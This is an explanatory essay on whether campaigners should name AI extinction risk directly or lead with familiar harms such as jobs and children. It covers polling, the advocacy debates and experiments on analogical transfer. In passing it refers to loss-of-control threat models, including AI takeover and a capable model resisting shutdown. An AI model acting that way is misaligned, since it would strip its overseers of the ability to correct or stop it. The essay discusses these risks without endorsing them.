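# Direct and indirect framing of AI risk for the public

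## What is being compared, and how familiar is the risk to the public?

Direct and indirect framing are two ways of talking to the public about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. The worry is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and either lose control of them or use them to do unprecedented damage, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its prospects. This is called an existential risk. Some AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies take it seriously, while other people think it is far-fetched.

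People who take AI risk seriously disagree about how to raise it with the public. Some tell people plainly that AI could kill them all. Others start with something the audience already knows or worries about, such as jobs or children, and some of them never go beyond that topic.

### The messages

Direct framing means naming the catastrophic danger itself. The best-known example is the CAIS statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Many researchers and executives signed it, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

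Indirect framing approaches the danger of an AI catastrophe through another subject. In a substitute message, the speaker discusses only a familiar harm, such as job loss, and never mentions the catastrophe. The hope is that people who want AI regulated to protect their jobs will support rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. In a bridging message, the speaker starts with the familiar concern and then names the catastrophe. A message that uses an analogy or a broader idea is also a bridging message if the speaker goes on to connect it to the danger from AI. Otherwise the audience has to make that connection without help, a step psychologists call transfer.

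These invented examples all concern one danger, AI that nobody can control.

| Form | Sample message |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people. Nobody knows how to control it, and it could kill everyone on Earth." |
| Substitute | "Companies are racing to build AI that will take your job, and nobody is making them slow down." |
| Bridging | "Companies are racing to build AI that will take your job. The same race is leading to machines that nobody can control, and those could kill everyone." |
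| Analogy, left unfinished | "We never hated the animals we drove out. We were cleverer than they were, and we wanted the land." |
| Broader idea, left unfinished | "Nobody should be allowed to build a thing they don't know how to switch off." |

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, a speaker puts the same fact in different ways, as when a surgeon tells a patient either that 90 people in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses one aspect of an issue over others, as when one politician talks about what a railway will cost and another about how much time it will save. Direct and indirect framing are kinds of emphasis framing. The messages in the table contain different facts, so if two groups in an experiment respond differently to them, the reason may be that one group learned something the other did not.

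### What a message can change

"Does it work?" is too vague a question to test, because a message can succeed in one respect and fail in another. There are at least seven outcomes to keep apart:

- attention: whether people notice the message and keep reading, watching or searching;
- understanding: whether they can explain what the danger is and how it might come about;
- belief: how probable they think it is;
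- concern: how much it troubles them;
- policy support: whether they favour a given law, standard or pause;
- salience: how high they rank the issue among the problems they think matter;
- action: whether they write to a representative, give money, protest, or vote on it.

Pollsters often fail to separate belief in a risk from concern about it. In spring 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, pointed out that respondents could have taken the question to be about how likely this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious it made them. They therefore used separate questions for probability and for worry in daily life, and found that 72% of US adults worried only a little or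 not at all about AI's negative effects. So a person can tell a pollster that the end of humanity is concerning and still rarely think about it.

### What a survey experiment adds

A poll records what people think in a given week but gives little evidence of why. Repeating it after a campaign does not isolate the campaign's effect, since other things will have happened in the meantime. Search data have a similar problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, argues for leading with familiar harms. It reports very few searches for "AI extinction", even after the CAIS statement, and almost none for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides and linked them to chatbots. The paper concludes that a story about a child reached people whom warnings of extinction had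 not. That may be right, but the two kinds of story differed in timing, audience and amount of coverage, and the search data cannot separate the effect of a story's subject from the effect of how much news there was about it.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages and then ask them all the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including age, politics, prior worry and exposure to recent news. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference. Researchers also need a control group that reads nothing about AI. Without one, they can learn that one message worked better than another, but not whether the better one helped or the worse one did harm.

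The smaller the groups in an experiment, the more their results can differ by chance. In a poll of about 2,000 people, sampling error is roughly 2 percentage points either way. If researchers split those people into two equal groups and about half of each group agrees with a statement, the gap between the groups can reach about 4 points by chance. With groups of 250, it can reach almost 9. Small experiments can therefore miss real effects, and a finding of "no significant difference" in one is weak evidence that two messages work equally well.

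Respondents in a survey experiment have agreed to read whatever appears on the screen, so even a large experiment provides little evidence about whether a message would get people's attention, which a real campaign has to do first. These experiments also usually record answers given a few minutes later rather than actions.

### Three claims to test

Behind the disagreement over framing are three claims about how people come to engage with an unfamiliar risk.

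The naming claim is that people engage with the danger only when someone names it. For this to hold, a direct message must shift belief, concern or policy support compared with a control group, and messages that omit the danger must not change people's views on extinction and loss of control. An experiment would count against the claim if talk of lost jobs, or an unfinished analogy, made people think extinction more likely.

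The familiarity claim is that people engage with AI risk only through something they already know or care about. If this is true, readers of a direct message should answer much as the control group does, or turn away from the subject, while readers of a substitute or bridging message should change their views. If a direct message works by itself, the claim is false, no matter how well the message about jobs works.

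The sequence claim is that the two work best with the familiar concern first and the danger second. To support it, a bridging message has to work better than either half alone and better than the same two halves in reverse order. Without the second comparison, its success might come from the added content rather than the order.

The naming claim and the familiarity claim are easy to refute because both contain the word "only", and both could be false. Their defenders can then fall back on the weaker claim that one approach works better than the other, but which one works better depends heavily on the outcome measured. A message about jobs could plausibly do more to raise the salience of AI, while a message about extinction does more to raise belief in extinction. A study that measures only general worry about AI cannot distinguish these effects.

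### Is the risk still unfamiliar?

The case for starting with something familiar depends on the assumption that the public is unfamiliar with the danger itself. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, but it needs a good deal of qualification for the United States in late 2026.

On 13–15 September 2026 the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. That group included 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) adds that 48% wanted a pause in development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Politico's summary, which Common Dreams quotes, was that 63% of Americans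 say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is fair enough, though 26 of the 63 points come from people who chose "moderate".

A poll two weeks later got a higher figure with a softer question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

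In the same poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Most people who warn of extinction, however, focus on loss of control. Much of the public seems to have accepted that AI might threaten human survival without having loss of control in mind, so campaigners may find that their reasoning is unfamiliar even to people who know the conclusion.

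Other pollsters used different thresholds. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument on whether extinction from AI was likely. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, counted those who saw a high risk. An October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News is known here only through a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 adults about the risk within set time periods.

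| Date | Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov, in Elsey and Moss | AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, no time limit | 44% |
| April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| October 2025 | YouGov, in SmarterArticles | AI very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
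| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | Extinction because of AI likely (registered voters) | 27% |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

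The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend. Elsey and Moss asked the same people on the same day about two time limits, and the share more than doubled with the longer one. The difference between 27% in June 2026 and 63% in September also doesn't show that opinion changed sharply over the summer, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten can consistently say that it is not likely and that the risk is moderate.

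Two comparisons are closer to fair. The share of YouGov respondents who answered "very or somewhat likely" rose from 44% to 53% in two and a half years. The share who were concerned rose from 46% in YouGov's 2023 poll to 73% in Quinnipiac's, and the share who were "very" concerned rose from 18% to 38%. Some of that rise in concern probably comes from the wording, because Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than YouGov's "end the human race". Belief and concern have most likely both grown, but these polls can't show exactly how much.

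There is another reason not to rely too heavily on any single number. Elsey and Moss worried that on a subject so new to most respondents, a pollster may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. In their own poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% of Americans in an earlier Monmouth University poll. Elsey and Moss had offered more answer options, which may explain part of the gap. But Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and they suspect that this phrase made respondents think of hostile machines. If a few words in a question can have that effect, it's hard to believe that the underlying views were very settled in 2023. Whether they have become more settled since then is a separate question from whether more people now agree.

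### Agreement is not salience

People can agree that AI might destroy humanity and still rank it well below other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, in line with other polls, but that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers think this matters because elites and institutions tend to settle policy on issues the public does not rank highly, and they expect the technology lobby to do well when that happens. They also use the ranking, along with their own message test, to argue for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction.

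Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters measured belief and salience in the same people. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Another figure from the poll, 25%, is the share who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, so more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely gave priority to other issues. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly probably did not think extinction likely, although rounding could change that proportion considerably because the shares are so small. Jain attributes the gap between belief and priority to the danger staying theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

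The warnings and incidents of late summer 2026 came just before the congressional elections of 3 November, but AI still ranked low among voters' concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. In an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues, and 85% counted the economy. According to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said after the vote that AI came last, at 1%, in his firm's polling on what had driven people's votes.

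The gap between 44% and 1% is again mostly due to the questions. Pew let respondents call as many issues very important as they liked, Jain let them choose two, and Buchanan asked what had decided their vote. AI does worse when respondents can choose fewer issues, as one would expect of an issue that many people care about but few put first. The stricter questions are probably more informative for anyone hoping to influence politicians.

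When AI ranks high among public fears, extinction is seldom the reason. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which used data from spring 2026. For *Focus Poll* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI in their own words in March and April 2026. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found the same pattern even though it listed extinction as an option. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, against 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems. Both sides of the argument over framing can use these results, and no poll can settle which side is right. Advocates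 of indirect framing can say the results show what the public already worries about, while advocates of direct framing can answer that people do not volunteer a danger they rarely hear about in detail.

People sometimes act on issues with low salience. In the same November elections, as Mills notes, the side opposing new data centers (the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on) won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those voters faced a yes-or-no question about a specific project in their own area. They may have cared far more about electricity prices and water supplies than about human survival, so the results are poor evidence about existential risk. They do suggest that an issue near the bottom of a national ranking can still bring out a majority when voters face a concrete decision.

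## Why do advocates disagree about naming the danger outright?

The voters who turned down data centers in November 2026 didn't need an opinion on human extinction to do so. People who worry about AI have argued for nearly twenty years over whether they can win support in a similar way, by appealing to nearer concerns, or have to convince the public of the danger itself. For a long time the usual alternative to naming the danger was philosophy, and appeals to jobs and children came fairly late.

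### From the far future to "you might die"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, was among the first to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spent much of the late 2000s writing about how to reason well, partly because he hoped clearer thinkers would be able to follow the argument about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite his 2007 paper on the biases that distort people's judgement of global risks as a sign that people in the field have long worried about getting through to the public.

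Members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, often took another route. They began with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. *The Long-Term Future*, an introduction on the movement's website, opens with the point that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, and only then turns to extinction. The reasoning is that extinction would prevent all those lives, so even a slight reduction in the risk does enormous good.

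Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, accepted this reasoning in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015) but doubted that it would motivate many people. Baum cited a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years from now by 25% a year and lives saved 100 years from now by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people 20 years from now or about 2,200 people a century from now, and people thousands of years away count for almost nothing.

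Baum proposed two alternatives. One was to point out that most of the catastrophes could happen soon, which gives even people who care only about themselves and their children a reason to prevent them. The other was to look for co-benefits, meaning benefits unrelated to catastrophe, and to fit safety measures into things people already do. For example, making a building more energy-efficient cuts greenhouse gas emissions and often saves the owner money, and a town can prepare for storm surges as part of its ordinary planning. Baum suggested that worries about other technologies could lead to general rules that would also cover AI.

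Both sides of the present dispute can cite Baum. Telling people that a catastrophe could happen soon is direct framing without the distant future, while promoting a measure for its co-benefits is close to a substitute message. But he also thought that co-benefits would not always be enough. Giving up a technology such as AI altogether would be a large sacrifice, because AI could also solve various social problems, and he thought that sometimes only the benefits to the far future could justify it. So advocates may be able to win modest rules without mentioning the danger, but those who want companies to stop building the most powerful systems probably have to explain why.

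In 2022 two writers in the effective altruism movement argued for leaving philosophy out of the pitch to newcomers. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, thought it was enough to claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics and engineered diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who did not consider himself a longtermist, reasoned that each further claim gives newcomers another chance to disagree. He wanted to spend the conversation on these two claims because he found them weird and thought newcomers were right to doubt them at first. Critics in the comments replied that people also need a reason to think anyone can reduce the risk, and that someone who already works against factory farming won't switch merely because extinction matters too.

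Alexander (2022), a psychiatrist and blogger, was blunter in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a forecast that gave AI powerful enough to transform society a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone they knew. People can understand this warning without first agreeing to value someone in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. It also directs their objections to the most important question, which is whether the chance is really that high.

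The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was just coming out, replied in the comments that nobody can work out by reasoning alone which idea will catch on, since reactions differ between audiences and even between wordings. He also worried that people who join a cause because of a substitute message will follow that message's reasoning when circumstances change. For example, people persuaded to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which kills more animals. MacAskill therefore preferred to promote what he fundamentally believed, which was longtermism. The same reasoning favours direct framing for someone whose fundamental belief is that AI may kill everyone.

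The following year, the CAIS statement did what Nanda and Alexander had recommended. It named extinction, listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and left out moral philosophy. Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue against leading with extinction, still consider it the most successful attempt so far to get the public and the press to notice the danger. From then on, the main alternative to naming extinction was to talk about harms people could already see.

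### Soares's argument for plain speech

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. A few months before the book came out, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accused many people who understand the danger, especially those working on policy in Washington, of cowardice. His argument, which he spelled out further in the comments, runs roughly like this:

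1. Listeners take their cue from the speaker. If someone talks about extinction as though it were shameful to believe in, people treat it that way. If the speaker treats it as a serious threat, they are more likely to do the same.
2. Speakers have no reason to be ashamed, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem.
3. Advocates who think they have seen the message fail have often seen only an apologetic version of it fail. Many also mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that the audience will react badly.
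4. When advocates talk about a milder worry instead, they use up their time with a politician who never hears about the main danger. They may also turn potential allies into opponents, if those people agree about extinction but dislike rules for lesser harms.
5. People notice when a remedy doesn't fit the danger. Anyone who believed that AI was about to kill everyone would hardly ask companies for an annual report, so listeners suspect another motive.

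When Soares calls for courage, he means the content of the message rather than its tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator that he need not agree, and that they can work together on other things in the meantime. Soares objects when someone who mainly fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) tells an official that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He also objects when someone who thinks the chance of extinction is large says that even a very small chance deserves attention. His objections are mostly to messages that replace the speaker's main concern with a different one. A speaker who begins with bioweapons and then says that she mainly fears losing control of AI has done what he asks.

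His evidence comes from private dinners and book endorsements. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years. The guests had misjudged the official, but the story doesn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone, because the official already held the view.

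Soares says he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone with whom they had a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, thought the subject important, and most endorsed the book. Few celebrities replied to cold emails, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so publicly. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up trying to keep a table of all their attempts, and Soares suspects he has forgotten a few failures.

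The response from national security professionals is impressive for a book with that title, and it surprised even Soares, but it is little evidence of how the general public would react. These readers had a book-length argument, and nobody sent a similar group a book that opened with AI's effect on jobs. Soares was also asking his readers to preorder the book, which gave him a reason to present the response as a sign of momentum.

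### One veto, two explanations

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. That understates it, since the final text also required developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. But he is right that the bill was not presented as an answer to a looming threat of extinction.

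The friend, who helped write California's SB 1047, thinks the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares, who had advised the drafters to name extinction and call for rules strong enough to prevent it, thinks the bill was too mild for politicians to see what it was for. As evidence, he quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Cruz said regulation would set the United States behind China, and Vance said it would entrench the established technology companies. However, neither man had a vote on a state bill, and neither mentions SB 1047 in the remarks Soares quotes.

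Both explanations predict the veto, so it can't settle the disagreement. Testing them against each other would require a second bill with the same requirements and an open reference to extinction, and no legislature has made that comparison. Soares concedes that the episode did not show whether his view or his friend's was correct.

Even that comparison might not end the argument, because people in it disagree about what counts as success. A critic in the comments asked who would have changed sides for a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have. Soares had no strong view on whether a bill about extinction would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this could be hindsight. He thinks SB 1047 harmed that conversation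 by implying that annual safety reports could deal with the problem. His critic thought SB 1047 would have made an AI takeover less likely. If one of them counts laws and the other counts what politicians say afterwards, both could still think they were right after a blunter bill failed.

Later events have been just as hard to interpret. When Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was, some of Soares's friends thought Cruz was being dismissive, but Soares thought he was starting to think about the danger. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that a blunt message succeeding in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. The critic in the comments attributed the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff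 had been receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had helped change the mood.

### How sure should a speaker sound?

The most useful objection to Soares came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed of what they say, but thought it a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Some listeners may already disagree with it, while others are unsure or have never considered it. They may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and they lose the chance to say that the claim isn't obvious and ask for reasons. Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts are harder to accept. He has found it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what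 belongs to humans.

Soares largely agreed. He said he didn't want anyone to condescend or pretend something was obvious to them when it wasn't, and he reworded the sentence at issue. He was thinking of people who spend so much time debating whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound uncertain when an official asks how bad things are. He said most of them are quite sure that it's reckless to build superintelligence with so little idea of what one is doing, and that they should say that first. Others in the thread doubted that this happens often, and suspected that people hedge because they fear their position is unpalatable.

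Speakers who are less sure than Soares have to work out what they can honestly say with confidence. One commenter, who doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, pointed out that a speaker can be just as confident about a more modest claim, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another argued that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly tell officials that AI development is ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it could leave the world worse off. This commenter compared such a speaker to leftists in Iran who confidently said the Shah's regime should end, even though much depended on how it ended.

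Shlegeris and Soares both want speakers to name the danger, but they disagree about how certain a speaker should sound. Experimenters would have to vary how certain a message sounds separately from whether its framing is direct or indirect. Otherwise a direct message could fail because of its tone, and they might wrongly conclude that it failed because it named the danger.

### The strategic case for familiar harms

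Advocates of indirect framing expect industry lobbyists to control AI policy if voters give the issue little priority. Trippenbach and colleagues think a campaign can raise its priority only by beginning with harms that voters already feel. They also think that people recoil from reminders of their own deaths. In their plan, groups with different concerns, such as jobs or children's safety, press for action and together create "policy demand". Their model is environmental policy, in which air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate issues and eventually became one agenda.

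The plan then depends on those laws leading to action on extinction risk. Suppose public anger over chatbots and suicide leads a legislature to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. The state would then have institutions it could also use against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues call this plausible but not automatic. Legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating institutions of wider use. The industry might also organise against what it calls a moral panic. Campaigners would therefore have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules.

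The plan's weakest part is probably that an auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers learns little about whether a more capable model would resist a shutdown. Someone would still have to argue for that second check on its own merits. But most voters could support the plan without believing anything new, and it could produce useful laws even if Soares is wrong about how people respond to plain speech.

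Some people who talk about present harms don't want to lead the public on to existential risk. In June 2023, a month after the CAIS statement, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and described warnings of existential risk as fearmongering. For anyone who holds this view, present harms are the whole subject, so a message about them is direct. Such people may support the same bill as advocates of indirect framing, but once it becomes law, they have no reason to pursue the further bills those advocates want.

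In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) answered *Nature*'s editors with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. By that standard, people would have to be almost certain the danger isn't real before setting it aside, and Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have the expertise for that. He also saw no need to choose between present and future risks, since regulators have to deal with both.

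Price gives governments a good reason to study even an unlikely catastrophe. Campaigners should be more careful with his rule because, as one of Soares's commenters observed, many people have learned to ignore anyone who says a tiny chance of something terrible demands their attention. Price notes that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

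ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, works much as Soares recommends. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

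In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI puts the total at over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. It says that more than 110 UK lawmakers have joined a coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, and that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. ControlAI regards Britain as its proof of concept and is repeating the approach in Canada, Germany and the United States. It says that in the United States it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025 on extinction risk and the need for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

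By March 2026 a member of the British coalition had submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, and it was the first proposed UK legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Part of the amendment would require a minister to write a report, a duty about as mild as those Soares complained of in SB 1047, but the amendment also contains binding powers.

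Most of these figures come from the campaign itself. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be unusually open to the subject, and joining a coalition commits them to little. No one briefed a comparable group about jobs or children to see whether more of them would sign. Even so, the campaign has more than 110 supporters in one country, which makes it hard to argue that politicians always recoil from plain talk about superintelligence. The phrase they signed up to may have helped, because national security is a familiar concern for any politician. This unusually direct campaign may therefore owe some of its success to bridging.

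Lawmakers also bring up the danger among themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable where members worried about sensitive government data in chatbots and about AI-generated pornography using real people's likenesses. The discussion also turned to existential concerns.

### Is it candid to lead with a lesser worry?

Soares says people regularly call him an idealist who wants to escape a choice between honesty and effectiveness. He answers that candour works, so advocates don't have to choose. Experiments may prove this wrong. If they do, advocates will still have to decide whether it is honest to lead with a worry that isn't their main one.

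A substitute message can be true and still give the audience a false idea of why the speaker is talking to them. An advocate who worries about both unemployment and extinction deceives nobody by giving a talk about unemployment. But one who cares little about unemployment, and uses the audience's fear of it to get a law passed for another purpose, is hiding something the audience would probably want to know. Alexander applied a similar standard to his opponents. He thought longtermism was a poor way to introduce the danger, but he said that philosophers who are really motivated by it should say so.

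Baum offers the best defence of appealing to what people already care about. He thinks people appreciate it when advocates find out what matters to them, and that it can be disrespectful to expect them to drop everything because researchers have decided that something else matters more. In his examples, though, people get the benefit they are acting for. The owner of the energy-efficient building does save money. A worker who supports an AI law because she fears for her job gets no such benefit if the law only makes companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. By this standard, an advocate can fairly lead with jobs if the proposal would protect jobs, but should otherwise give the audience the real reason for it.

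Concealment may also have a practical drawback. Soares thinks that advocates who talk to politicians only about bioweapons damage their future credibility, and will exasperate the same politicians if they come back a year later to say that everyone is going to die. He gives no example of this. Researchers could test his claim by showing people a message about jobs, telling some of them afterwards that the speaker's main worry was extinction, and then asking everyone how much they trust the speaker.

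## Do people carry a related idea over to an unfamiliar risk unaided?

An advocate may talk about jobs, or tell a story about the animals that people drove out, and count on listeners to think of human extinction themselves. Experiments on transfer going back to 1980 suggest that people often miss such connections, even minutes after reading the information they need to make them.

### The fortress and the tumour

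Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A patient will die unless a doctor destroys a tumour in his stomach, and the doctor can't operate. A strong ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in its path. A weak ray would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are destructive only where they meet.

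Some students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, but each had mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divided his army, sent a small group down each road, and had them all arrive at the same time.

The general's plan solves the doctor's problem if rays replace the soldiers. But most students used the plan only when the experimenters suggested doing so.

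| What students had read | Hint to use it? | Group size | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones | No | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story only | No | 17 | 41% |
| Fortress story only | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones | Yes | 12 | 92% |

All the students had memorised three stories. The hint was only that one of the stories might help, so students had to work out which one and how. With the hint, 11 out of 12 solved the puzzle, compared with 3 out of 15 without it. The difference wasn't due to memory, because both groups had recalled about three-quarters of the fortress story. Of the 15 students without a hint, 12 said they had never thought of using the stories. Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of the 15 had noticed the parallel and used it to solve the puzzle.

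Already having the puzzle in mind didn't help. Another 20 students worked on it for ten minutes, read the fortress story, and then tried again. Only 35% found the solution then, about the same as those who read the story first. So an audience already worried about AI won't necessarily see why someone is telling them about animals.

These were small groups of undergraduates, and the gap between 20% and 41% could be chance. The evidence that the hint helps is much stronger. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with a hint did significantly better.

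The results partly support the claim that people engage with a danger only when someone names it. Most students needed help, but some didn't, so "only" is too strong even for this puzzle. The help they needed was also closer to a hint than to a full explanation.

### Noticing a parallel and using it

*Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, divides the successful students' reasoning into three steps. They noticed that the story was related to the puzzle, matched up the parts (the fortress with the tumour, the army with the rays), and then worked out what the general's plan would mean for the doctor.

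Surface similarity mainly helps people notice that an earlier example is relevant. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people learning statistics or computer programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but they transfer ideas much less often between cases that look different and come from different subjects. This makes sense if people search their memories using whatever is in front of them, so that a doctor and a tumour remind them of other things about doctors and tumours rather than of the general.

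Once people have the two cases side by side, shared structure (parts that relate to one another in the same way) matters more. Gick and Holyoak tested this with a second story about the same general, who again divided his army among the roads to the same fortress. This time he was staging a parade to impress a dictator, with no mines to avoid and nothing to destroy. All the students who read this story were given the hint, and 49% solved the puzzle, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. The two stories looked much alike, but the general's problem in the second was less like the doctor's.

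Messages about AI can fail at either step. A message about job losses could easily remind people of a warning about loss of control, since both are about AI, but the two differ in structure. Employers who replace their staff get what they want from the machines, whereas in a loss of control nobody does. The unfinished story about animals has the opposite problem. Its structure fits well, because a cleverer party pushes out a weaker one without hating it, but nothing in it would make anyone think of computers. Judging by these experiments, the person telling it could largely fix that by mentioning AI. A speaker who has talked only about jobs has more to add, because they still have to explain how a loss of control differs.

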